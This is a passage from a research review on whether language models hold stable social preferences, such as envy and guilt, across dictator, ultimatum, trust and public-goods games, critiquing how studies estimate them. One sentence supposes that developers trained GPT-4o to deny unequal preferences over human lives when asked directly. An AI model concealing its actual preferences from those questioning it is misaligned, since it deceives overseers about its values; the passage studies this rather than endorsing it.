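and attributed the method to Blanco and colleagues. In their modified dictator game, however, the quantity subtracted was the equal payoff, as a fraction of £20, that the dictator found just as good as keeping everything. A dictator who would accept £8 each in place of the £20 has β = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Someone who minds being ahead will settle for a small equal payoff, so a low number correctly indicates strong guilt. Replacing it with the share offered turns the scale upside down. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62 per cent, gets a guilt coefficient of 0.38, and GPT-4, which offered 46 per cent, gets 0.54. A proposer who offered nothing would get 1.

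The formula also gives almost any proposer a higher guilt coefficient than the human average used for comparison. Ross and colleagues took their human values from Fehr and Schmidt, whose average guilt coefficient is 0.315, and any proposer who offers less than 68.5 per cent scores higher. The people in Blanco and colleagues' experiment offered 40 per cent on average in the ultimatum game, so the same formula would give them a guilt coefficient of 0.60, higher than that of all six language models.

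Repairing the formula would not be enough, because offers in an ultimatum game depend on the fear of rejection. Blanco and colleagues found that, given how their responders behaved, even an entirely selfish proposer would have done best to offer half. This was one reason they chose not to infer guilt from offers. GPT-4's offer of 46 per cent is consistent with any level of guilt, from none to strong.

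The finding about envy is better supported, since it uses the lowest offer that a responder accepts more than half the time. Most of the language models accepted lower offers than people usually do. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which no envy coefficient can explain if the offers include an equal split.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* followed the same approach with Gemma-7B, an earlier and smaller relative of Gemma 3, and pots from 2 to 10. It reports an envy coefficient of about 0.454 and a guilt coefficient of about 0.542. The guilt coefficient equals one minus an average offer of 45.8 per cent, which is close to the 46 to 48 per cent reported with gendered personas. It therefore appears to come from the inverted formula and not to measure guilt. Telling Gemma that the players were called Joseph or Kelly made little difference. The lowest acceptable offer was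 about 1.52 with a male responder and 1.46 with a female one.

The envy coefficient conflicts with the study's own description of the choices, which is that Gemma accepted any positive offer. A responder with α = 0.454 rejects every share below

0.454 / (1 + 2 · 0.454) = 0.238,

or 23.8 per cent of the pot. She would turn down 1 out of any pot of 5 or more, and 2 out of a pot of 9 or 10. Somebody who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an envy coefficient of at most 1/8, or 0.125. The two statements are compatible only for pots of up to 4. Small pots may also be the source of the error, because accepting 1 out of 4 shows only that α is no more than 0.5, and accepting 1 out of 3 only that it is no more than 1. Averaging such upper limits overstates envy, when the choices from the largest pot already impose the tightest limit. If the description of Gemma's choices is right, its envy is much lower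 than the study reports, and lower than the human average by more than the study claims.

Comparing Gemma-7B's choices with the dictator games does not show that envy depends on the game, although it looks like the second view's best evidence. The envy coefficients that Cook and colleagues published for the dictator games run from 1.10 to 3.30, which would mean rejecting any share below 34 to 43 per cent, while Gemma-7B accepts 10 per cent. But the coefficients were estimated for other language models, and a coefficient of zero fits the dictator games equally well. To show that envy depends on the game, a researcher would have to measure it in the same language model across two games that can both reveal it.

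## The view that no stable preference lies behind the choices

Sceptics doubt that a stable preference lies behind language models' choices. They argue that a preference over payoffs should not depend on details that leave the payoffs unchanged, such as which option comes first, but the models' choices do depend on such details. A researcher can still fit a utility function to those choices, and it may fit well, so they conclude that a good fit is not evidence of a preference.

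Someone who thinks preferences are regular within a context accepts the second step and fits separate parameters to each context. Sceptics answer that this stops making sense when the contexts differ only in trivial details. A chooser might care about a tenant and not a bank, but it would be odd to care about equality only when the equal split is labelled option A.

### Fitting a utility function to a position bias

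Blanco and colleagues' modified dictator game, with its list of choices between £20 for the chooser and an equal split, can illustrate the third step. Imagine a chooser with a guilt coefficient (β) of 0.42 who also favours whichever option comes first, as if it were worth £3 more. A researcher who knew nothing of this bias would draw these conclusions:

| Presentation | Lowest equal split he takes over the £20 | Apparent β |
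|---|---|---|
| No position bias | £12 each | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| £20 option always first | £15 each | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Equal split always first | £9 each | 0.55 to 0.60 |

Each list has a single switching point, so the choices look consistent, but the two biased estimates lie on opposite sides of 1/2. The researcher would predict from one estimate that the chooser keeps everything in an ordinary dictator game, and from the other that he gives half.

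A chooser who ignores the payoffs and always takes the first option looks just as consistent. Their apparent β is 0 or less when the £20 is listed first, and 1 or more when the equal split is listed first.

One of these two choosers has a real but distorted preference and the other has none, and researchers cannot use a good fit to tell them apart. This is a reason to distrust the fit, but it does not show that language models are like the second chooser. To show that, sceptics need evidence that no stable preference remains after researchers remove the effects of order and wording.

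### Order and answer format

Cook and colleagues found that disguising the dictator game changes the offers, but their disguises also changed who received the money. The experiments below have cleaner manipulations, but they use paint colours, résumés, opinion surveys and gambles rather than money-sharing games, so applying their results to generosity or envy means inferring from one kind of choice to another.

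Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, asked nine language models which of two wall colours was better for a child's room, and asked three of them to pick the stronger of two job candidates. They sorted the colours into four levels of quality and tested each model on one pair per level, selecting pairs on which the model's choice changed with the order of the options. At a sampling temperature of 0, the models chose by position at least 98 per cent of the time in 35 of the 36 cases. Because the pairs were selected this way, the result does not show how common order effects are.

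The choices may have flipped because the language models were indifferent and picked the first option only to break a tie. The researchers tested this by repeating 12 of the colour comparisons at temperature 1, using both orders equally often. If the language models were indifferent, each colour should win about half the time, but in eight of the 12 comparisons one colour won significantly more often. *Fragile Preferences*, the earlier version of the study (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), reports 50 repetitions per order, and with 100 answers a split of 61 to 39 is enough for significance. In those eight comparisons, the order of the options had led the language model at temperature 0 to pick the colour it chose less often at temperature 1.

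Yin and colleagues call these preferences fragile, meaning real but weak enough that changing the order of the options can reverse them. Their results therefore support the sceptics' second step but count against the claim that there is no preference at all. Language models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. GPT-4o-mini's choices also varied with the language used. It preferred Frosted Cyan to Transparent Ice Blue in English, preferred the reverse in Hebrew, and took whichever came first in Mandarin.

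Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the answer format by reversing the scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher could mistake the effect of a reversed scale for a cultural difference.

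In a second experiment, the same language models rated 600 pairs of cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models largely construct their answers in response to how they are questioned, a conclusion close to the sceptics' view. They allow, however, that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

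### Stated principles and actual choices

A language model with a stable preference for fairness should act on that preference as well as endorse it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, and then gave them specific situations in which each option matched a principle. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the situations. The gap averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini.

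Two of their categories concern social preferences. For fairness, the gap was 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini, or roughly one contrary answer in five and one in four. For reciprocity, it was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini. GPT-4.1's reciprocity figure is striking, but it comes from only four general questions and 23 situations.

The gaps are also hard to interpret because some situations differ in relevant ways. In one moral dilemma, the number of people a swerving car would hit rises from one to two. A person can consistently agree to sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two.

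A fairness item has a different problem. GPT-4.1 agreed in 10 of 11 wordings that pay should reflect contribution, which is a sign of stability. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 why a colleague who contributes 5 per cent less than others would insist on equal bonuses. It answered that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt put GPT-4.1 in the colleague's place, it answered that performance is hard to measure. The second answer looks self-serving, but GPT-4.1 never chose between equal and unequal bonuses.

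Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that the size of such gaps depends on which answers the models are allowed to give. They had 24 language models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas involve other people's interests but no payoff for the model. For each model, the researchers correlated the value rankings from the abstract questions with those from the dilemmas.

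When the language models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their answers to the two varied widely. It rose when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many of the models.

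Sceptics can point out that whether the same language model seems to follow its stated values depends on the list of answers it is given. But the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is harder for them to explain, because it suggests that the stronger stated priorities do carry over into the dilemmas once the researchers drop the weak comparisons. The later fall has a more mundane explanation, since some language models gave neutral answers in almost every dilemma, which left few choices from which to build a ranking.

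### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A person with a stable preference between two gambles should put a higher price on the one she would choose. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often violate this rule. In a typical reversal, someone offered either an 80 per cent chance of £10 or a 20 per cent chance of £40, both worth £8 on average, chooses the first gamble but asks a higher price for the second.

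A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used 28 pairs of gambles and asked for the choice and the two prices in separate conversations. If p is how often a language model chooses the safer gamble, and q is how often it prices that gamble higher, then the two methods disagree at a rate of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

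With the main wording, this rate was 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Random answers would disagree half the time, but they would also make p and q equal. Because p and q differed, the rate had to be at least |p − q|, which averaged 34.2 per cent at the lowest settings and 27.1 per cent at the highest. In most of the disagreements, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, as people tend to do. The reversals were therefore systematic, and more reasoning reduced them but did not eliminate them.

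These gambles involve no other person. In a social equivalent, a language model would choose £9 each over £20 for itself alone, but name £14 each when the researcher asks which equal payoff would be just as good as the £20. The choice implies a guilt coefficient of at least 0.55, while the stated amount implies 0.30.

### Human inconsistency

One reply is that people behave this way too. They reverse their choices between gambles, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) notes that they give different survey answers when the options come in a different order. Economists still estimate envy and guilt for people, so it seems unfair to hold language models to a higher standard.

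Sceptics respond that language models are more easily swayed than people. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reversed the answer options for questions on which a GPT model had given almost the same answer every time. A third of those answers changed, and the paper describes one of the shifts as much larger than is typical in people. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) adapted a human decision task for leading language models. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models reacted to small cues much more strongly than people did.

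The effect of answer order varies widely in size, however. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found that shuffling the answers left the ranking of language models unchanged. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined choices between rewards now and later. When the prompt gave no time horizon, the language models it singles out gave the same answer in both orders 92 to 98 per cent of the time. For most model families, order mattered more at particular horizons (20 to 50 years for Claude). A large order effect in one kind of choice may therefore not appear in another.

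A better answer for the sceptics is that people make their choices with real money at stake. The case that a language model has preferences depends almost entirely on consistency, so the same amount of inconsistency weakens it more than it weakens the case for human preferences.

### Averaging and noise

Another reply is that researchers can present every choice in both orders and average the results. This works for the invented chooser with a £3 position bias. He always keeps the £20 when the equal split is £8 or less and always takes a split of £15 or more. Between those amounts his choice depends on the order, so he picks each option half the time. The midpoint of that range, £11.50, gives a β of 0.425, almost exactly the true value. The chooser who always takes the first option picks each option half the time in every comparison, so the researcher correctly finds no preference.

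Averaging is less reliable if the bias changes with the quality of the options, as Yin and colleagues found. Suppose the bias is worth £1 when the equal split is below the true switching point and £5 when it is above. The choice then depends on the order of the options for equal splits from £11 to £16, and the midpoint of that range gives a β of 0.325. Yin and colleagues address this by sampling many answers at a higher temperature, where the better option should be chosen slightly more than half the time overall.

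Even then, averaging over both orders inflates the estimate of choice noise (λ). With λ at 1 and no position bias, a chooser picks an option that is £1 better 73 per cent of the time. With a £3 position bias, the average over both orders falls to 55 per cent. A researcher who ignored the order would estimate λ at about 5.

Swapping the order of the answers also does not separate all the irrelevant features. Huang (2026) points out that in a yes/no question the verdict, the answer word and its printed position coincide, so flipping the question cannot show which of them moved the answer. Huang therefore varies the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels independently, which gives eight versions. The same design would show how much of GPT-4's cooperation in Bauer and colleagues' experiment came from a habit of answering "B".

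*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the further assumption that the remaining inconsistency is random noise. The study gave seven open-weight language models every pair from four lists of 50 items. Two lists, one of jokes and one of people whom a runaway car might hit, called for judgement. The other two had correct answers, since the models compared cities by population and isotopes by half-life.

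Suppose a language model has one utility function, with independent noise of the same size for every item. If it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The language models violated this rule by more than such noise allows, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

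This is good evidence against the simplest noise formula, the one used to fit most social preferences. But the rule need not hold if some items are noisier than others. For example, A might have a utility of 2 and noise of 4, while B and C have utilities of 1 and 0 and noise of 0.5 each, where noise is the standard deviation of a normal distribution. A is then chosen over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 92 per cent, and A over C only 69 per cent. However, noise of this kind cannot produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's.

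The language models also broke the rule when comparing city populations. Cities have a correct order by population, so a violation could come from flaws in how language models compare things and is not by itself evidence of conflicting values.

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model contains several consistent preference orderings and that each answer draws on one of them. Such a mixture could also explain why GPT-4's minimum acceptable offers clustered at both $1 and $50. This explanation contradicts the view that a language model has one social preference, but it doesn't support the view that the model has no stable preferences.

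### Coherence in larger language models

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, usually sampled each prompt ten times, and fitted a utility function that allows some outcomes to be noisier than others.

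More capable language models made more coherent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent. The utility function also predicted new choices more accurately as capability rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes similarly in seven languages, with different option labels and under different phrasings of the question. If their answers depended mainly on these irrelevant details, the rankings should have differed widely.

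Sceptics can answer that a consistent broad ranking can hide inconsistency in close choices. A language model may always prefer saving a child to receiving a parrot but still choose inconsistently between two similar outcomes. GPT-4o-mini's rankings correlated highly across languages, yet Yin and colleagues found that its preferred shade of blue changed with the language. This matters for social preferences because a guilt coefficient depends on the exact amount at which the chooser switches. Near that amount, the options are almost equally good, so a small position bias can decide the choice.

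Those who hold this view can also object that Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of the options before fitting, which hides any order effect. Mazeika and colleagues respond that a language model expresses indifference by always picking "A". For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They add that averaging makes the utility function fit better.

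A simple position bias would produce the same pattern, because it determines the choice only when the options are close. The better fit does not distinguish the two explanations either, since averaging would improve the fit in both cases. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that indifference does not fully explain the pattern. There was an underlying preference in most of the order-dependent colour choices, and adding an explicit "tie" option did not remove the position effects.

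Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues challenge this finding. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others.

This does not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers may have trained it to deny unequal preferences when it can, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves say that it may deny them when asked directly. But a tenfold difference in value is too large to count as near-indifference, so at least one of the two formats is misleading, and we cannot tell which from a utility function fitted to the forced choices.

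### What would refute the sceptics

A suitable test would give one language model the list of choices from the modified dictator game in every combination of order, label and question direction. It would also ask the model to name the equal payoff that is as good as the £20. Sceptics should expect the apparent guilt coefficient to vary at least as much between these versions as between models. If it stayed within a narrow band, such as 0.40 to 0.45, they could no longer attribute it to how the researcher posed the question.

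Adding a "no preference" option would make the test harder to pass by accident. A chooser with a real switching point at £12 should use that option around £12 and hardly ever at £2 or £19. A chooser with no preference might use it everywhere, as GPT-4o did when comparing lives. GPT-4o's choices between the car and the money nearly pass a small version of this test, since they depended on order only at the middle amount.

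A language model that passed the test would have a stable preference in an elicitation task, but sceptics could still argue that no stable preference lies behind its behaviour in games with other players.

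## Whether generosity, trust and punishment fit together across games

If a language model has one coherent social preference, the same few parameters should explain its gifts, repayments and rejections. If its preferences are regular only within a given context, we may need separate parameters for each game. Sceptics expect no lasting pattern across games. To test these predictions, we first need to know what a given pair of coefficients implies in each game.

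### What one pair of coefficients implies

The table below gives the choices of six players who follow Fehr and Schmidt's utility function without mistakes. The pot is £20 in both the dictator and ultimatum games. In the trust game, the sender has transferred all of his £10, so the receiver holds £30. In the two-player public goods game, each pound in the pot pays each player 70p, and the player expects the other to contribute £6.

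| Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Dictator gift | Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | Returned in the trust game | Public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £0 | any | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | £0 | £6.67 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | £0 | £6.67 | £0 | £6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | £10 | any | £15 | £6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | £10 | £6.67 | £15 | £6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | £10 | £8.89 | £15 | £6 |

Returning a pound in the trust game costs the receiver £1 and narrows the gap by £2, as a gift does in the dictator game. Both choices therefore change at β = 1/2, and a receiver with β above that value returns enough to make the payoffs equal. Contributing a pound to the public good costs only 30p and narrows the gap by £1, so Blanco and colleagues show that anyone with β above 0.3 matches what they expect the other player to contribute. In the four-player version, with a return of 50p per pound, the threshold rises to 1/2.

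Three of the four choices depend only on guilt, so they can contradict each other. For example, the utility function doesn't allow a player who gives away half as a dictator to return nothing in the trust game. The lowest acceptable offer depends only on envy, so some pair of coefficients will always fit both a language model's generosity and its willingness to punish, unless the utility function rules out one of those choices by itself. Testing the envy coefficient requires a second game in which envy affects the player's choice.

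Trusting someone is such a choice. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a first mover who cooperates gets £14 if the other player does the same, but £7 against £17 if not. If he thinks the chance of cooperation is p, Blanco and colleagues show that he should cooperate only if

α < (7p − 3) / (10(1 − p)).

A player with no envy needs p above 43 per cent, and one with α = 1 needs it above 76 per cent. So people who reject low offers should also be less trusting than others with the same expectations.

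The player in the third row, with β = 0.4, keeps the whole pot as a dictator but contributes to the public good and returns cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A player who was simply generous or selfish would not make all three choices.

### How consistent people are

Blanco and colleagues measured each person's envy from ultimatum rejections and guilt from the modified dictator game, then compared the predictions with that person's other choices. The results for the 61 people with usable coefficients were:

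| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Of those who should | Of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect against a cooperator | β < 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

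The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half, and the third assumes that first movers knew how guilt coefficients were distributed in the group and expected everyone with β above 0.3 to return cooperation. In the first three rows, the predicted totals are reasonably close to the actual ones, but the predictions are often wrong about individuals. For example, the utility function predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing, and 17 did, but only seven of them were among the 20. In the last row, the predicted total is far off, but people with a low guilt coefficient were more likely to defect than the others.

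Blanco and colleagues fitted one pair of coefficients to everybody's choices and got plausible values of 0.91 for envy and 0.38 for guilt. But the estimated choice noise was about £13, in games that each started with a total of £20. Much of this noise comes from fitting the same coefficients to 61 different people, so a plausible average can reveal little about any single player.

A larger study had more success. *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) measured the preferences of 650 Danes with two lists of choices. In every choice, one option was 50 kroner for each person. In the first list, the alternative gave the other person 75 kroner and the chooser between 20 and 58. In the second, it gave the other person 25 and the chooser between 42 and 80. The two lists separately measure how much a person cares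 about someone who has more than they do and someone who has less. Because nobody can respond to the choices, neither fear nor retaliation affects them.

The researchers then examined whether these people honoured trust when they could take 90 and leave the sender 20, or take 40 and leave the sender 80. In terms of envy and guilt, a person should honour trust only if

7β − 4α > 5.

People who met the condition were more likely to do so. Concern for people with less also predicted contributions to a public goods game held about a year earlier. It predicted behaviour better than any of 21 other characteristics, including age, education and personality. A standard dictator game did not predict these choices well, which is discouraging for research on language models because much of it relies on that game.

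Other human evidence is mixed. According to Hedegaard and colleagues' review, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found in 2014 that people's helpfulness was correlated across five games played 124 days apart, a general tendency they called the "cooperative phenotype". The same review describes a 2012 study by Yamagishi and others in which rejecting ultimatum offers was unrelated to behaviour in other games. In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found inequality-averse, altruistic and mostly selfish types of people in all four datasets they studied, and these types were very stable over time.

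In people, concern for those who have less therefore seems to carry over from one game to another, at least when researchers measure it well. There is much less evidence that punishment does. A language model whose rejections were unrelated to its other choices would not be unusual by human standards.

### Generous dictators that accept a dollar

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four language models play the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, and collected 100 valid answers for each role. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a dictator, GPT-4o always gave $50 of $100, which is more than people give on average. In the ultimatum game, its answer as responder was always to accept $1.

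In Fehr and Schmidt's function, these answers require a guilt coefficient above 1/2 and an envy coefficient of at most about 0.01. That violates their assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but the pattern is coherent and many people share it. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 61 people had more guilt than envy. Among the Danes, the same is true of the 32 per cent who would pay to help both those with less and those with more, and of another 14 per cent who would pay to help those with less but were neutral towards those with more.

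Wang and colleagues also checked whether each language model's answers could pass for a person's, and GPT-4o's did in every game. But the check draws an answer from one game at a time, so a model that imitated a different person in each game would also pass.

The public goods game is a weak test of the guilt coefficient. Its 50-cent return means that a player with β above 1/2 should match the contributions he expects from the others. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen both gave more than people did in the dictator game. In the public goods game, DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half its endowment, which is consistent with its dictator giving if it expected the others to contribute half. Qwen contributed less than people did, perhaps because it expected little from the others or because it applies different standards in the two games. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected, so their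 data can't distinguish these explanations.

Llama alone gave answers almost as varied as those of a whole population of students. Relative to the range of possible answers, the average standard deviation of its choices was 0.218, compared with 0.231 for the students and 0.054 for GPT-4o. Its average in each game could look reasonable even if no single preference lay behind its answers.

The fitted preferences also depended on the instructions. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation or an age, significantly changed 36 per cent of the results. The share was highest for the lowest acceptable offer, at 52 per cent, and lowest for public goods contributions, at 12.5 per cent. The same personas did not significantly change how consistent choices were in budget tasks. These results fit the view that preferences are regular within a context but differ between contexts. They also suggest that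 readiness to punish is the least stable of those preferences.

Replacing the free-form answer with a list of 21 options changed 11 of the 20 results. Not all of these changes mean that preferences are unstable. In the ultimatum game, the options rose in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not give its usual answer of $1 even if its preference had not changed.

### Offers under the threat of rejection

An ultimatum proposer should offer at least as much as the same player would give as a dictator. Any reason for giving applies in both games, and the proposer also risks having the offer refused. This holds for every pair of coefficients in Fehr and Schmidt's function, and for any other preference over payoffs, as long as the proposer believes that a higher offer is more likely to be accepted.

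Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran this comparison on ten language models, with pots from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. The table shows each model's average as a percentage of the pot, giving equal weight to the five stakes:

| Language model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 |
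| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 |

Two of the model labels are doubtful because the appendix lists identifiers for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, not GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Only the first five language models offered more as proposers in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five did not distinguish between a game where the offer can be rejected and one where it can't.

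A less damaging explanation is that GPT-4 may have offered 22 per cent in the ultimatum game and 49 per cent in the other because the ultimatum prompt encouraged a low offer more strongly. Both prompts included the information that the smallest offer would earn the model the most money. But the ultimatum prompt also included a long explanation that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible.

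A second version of the ultimatum prompt shows how much the wording could matter. The researchers added the sentence "Respond as if you are human" near the end, although the prompt already began with a similar instruction. In their regressions, this raised offers by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 15 points for GPT-4. Kimi's average gift as a dictator was 30 points higher than its average offer as a proposer, so the added sentence had about as large an effect as the change of game. Wording explains the gap between games less well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose offers fell by 7 points with the added sentence.

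GPT-4o's dictator gift was more stable. The model gave exactly half in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same November 2024 version and instructions that did not recommend a low gift. It still gave 46 per cent under Polachek and colleagues' instructions. A guilt coefficient above 1/2 fits the model's usual gift in both experiments, though its behaviour as a proposer is harder to explain.

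Some newer models passed the comparison between the two games but behaved erratically within one of them. GPT-5.1 gave 46 per cent of 20 rupees, 13 per cent of 2,000 and 47 per cent of 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but a fifth of 2,000. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the best share to give does not depend on the size of the pot. Choice noise can make gifts drift steadily towards nothing or half as the stakes rise, but it can't make them fall and then recover.

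Half the prompts mentioned that the language model already had 493 rupees. A proposer who dislikes being ahead and counts this money should offer more, and one who ignores it should offer the same. Instead, offers fell for nine of the ten language models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. A richer proposer may be less afraid of rejection and so offer less without caring any less about the responder. In the human experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied, wealth had no significant effect.

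### Proposers, responders and their partners

If a language model plays both roles in the ultimatum game, its offers can be compared with what it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, did this with six language models and pots from $10 to $10,000. In some prompts the language model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. Its partner was either a person or another AI. These are the averages over all the prompts, as percentages of the pot:

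| Language model | Offer | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Language models that offer more also tend to demand more. The correlation is 0.89, compared with 0.40 for the people in Blanco and colleagues' experiment. With only six language models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to almost 1.

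This correlation does not show that each language model has a coherent preference. Mistral and Llama 3.2 contribute to it because they have high numbers in both columns, but no pair of coefficients with α of zero or more can explain offering more than half. An equal split would leave the proposer with more money and no inequality, and no responder with those preferences would refuse it. Likewise, dictator gifts and ultimatum offers have a correlation of 0.54 across Polachek and colleagues' ten language models, although five of the ten give more in the dictator game than they offer in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse a low offer.

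The correlation between games can be about zero even when every language model has stable preferences. If ten language models all had exactly the same stable preference, they would differ only by random noise. A correlation across language models shows whether their ranking stays the same from game to game. Researchers can test whether a single language model is coherent by checking whether one set of parameters explains all its choices, without comparing it to other models.

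GPT-5 mini passes that test comfortably. It offers little and accepts almost anything, as a player with no envy and a guilt coefficient below 1/2 would. Llama 3.3 fails the test because its offers and its demands imply different values of α. When playing for itself against another AI, it gave away nearly everything. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, a player does that only if α is below −1/2, which means they would rather give the other player a dollar than keep it, even when they are already behind. But as a responder in the same situation, Llama 3.3's demands rose with the stake, and a line fitted to its answers puts its lowest acceptable share of $10,000 at 53 per cent. A player turns down offers near half only if α is large and positive.

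DeepSeek's behaviour depends on its partner. It offered a person about half at every stake, whether playing for itself or advising someone. When it advised someone playing against an AI, it recommended offering 10 per cent. A selfish proposer might make the same offers if he thought that people would reject low offers and an AI would not. But when DeepSeek was the AI responding to a person's offer, it demanded between 13 and 27 per cent, depending on the stake, so it would have rejected the 10 per cent it recommended.

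Araujo and Uhlig measure the earnings lost to such mismatches, assuming that an AI responder has the same lowest acceptable share as the language model making the offer. By this measure, DeepSeek's advice loses 100 per cent of what the proposer could have earned. The figure for GPT-5 mini is 96 per cent, but this exaggerates the problem. GPT-5 mini recommended offering an AI about 0.7 per cent of the pot, and its own lowest acceptable share was about 0.8 per cent, so the measure treats a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point as an almost total loss.

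Most of the language models behaved differently depending on whether their partner was a person or an AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. A preference may reasonably depend on who receives the money, because only a person can spend it. Someone who holds the first view could therefore allow separate guilt coefficients for people and AIs with little change to that view. Adding separate coefficients for each stake and role is harder to defend.

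These context effects were highly regular for DeepSeek, Gemma and both versions of Llama, where the stake, the role and the partner together explained between 84 and 94 per cent of the variation in offers. This fits the second view, in which the parameters change between contexts but choices stay orderly within each one. Mistral's figure was only 14 per cent, which is closer to what a sceptic would expect. GPT-5 mini's was 29 per cent, but its offers were so consistently low that there was less variation to explain.

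### Trust and repayment

A player's repayments in the trust game should match their gifts in the dictator game, since both depend on the same guilt coefficient. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. They ran the tests between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe chatbots that companies have since replaced several times. In the trust game, both players started with 12 points. The sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenters tripled the amount.

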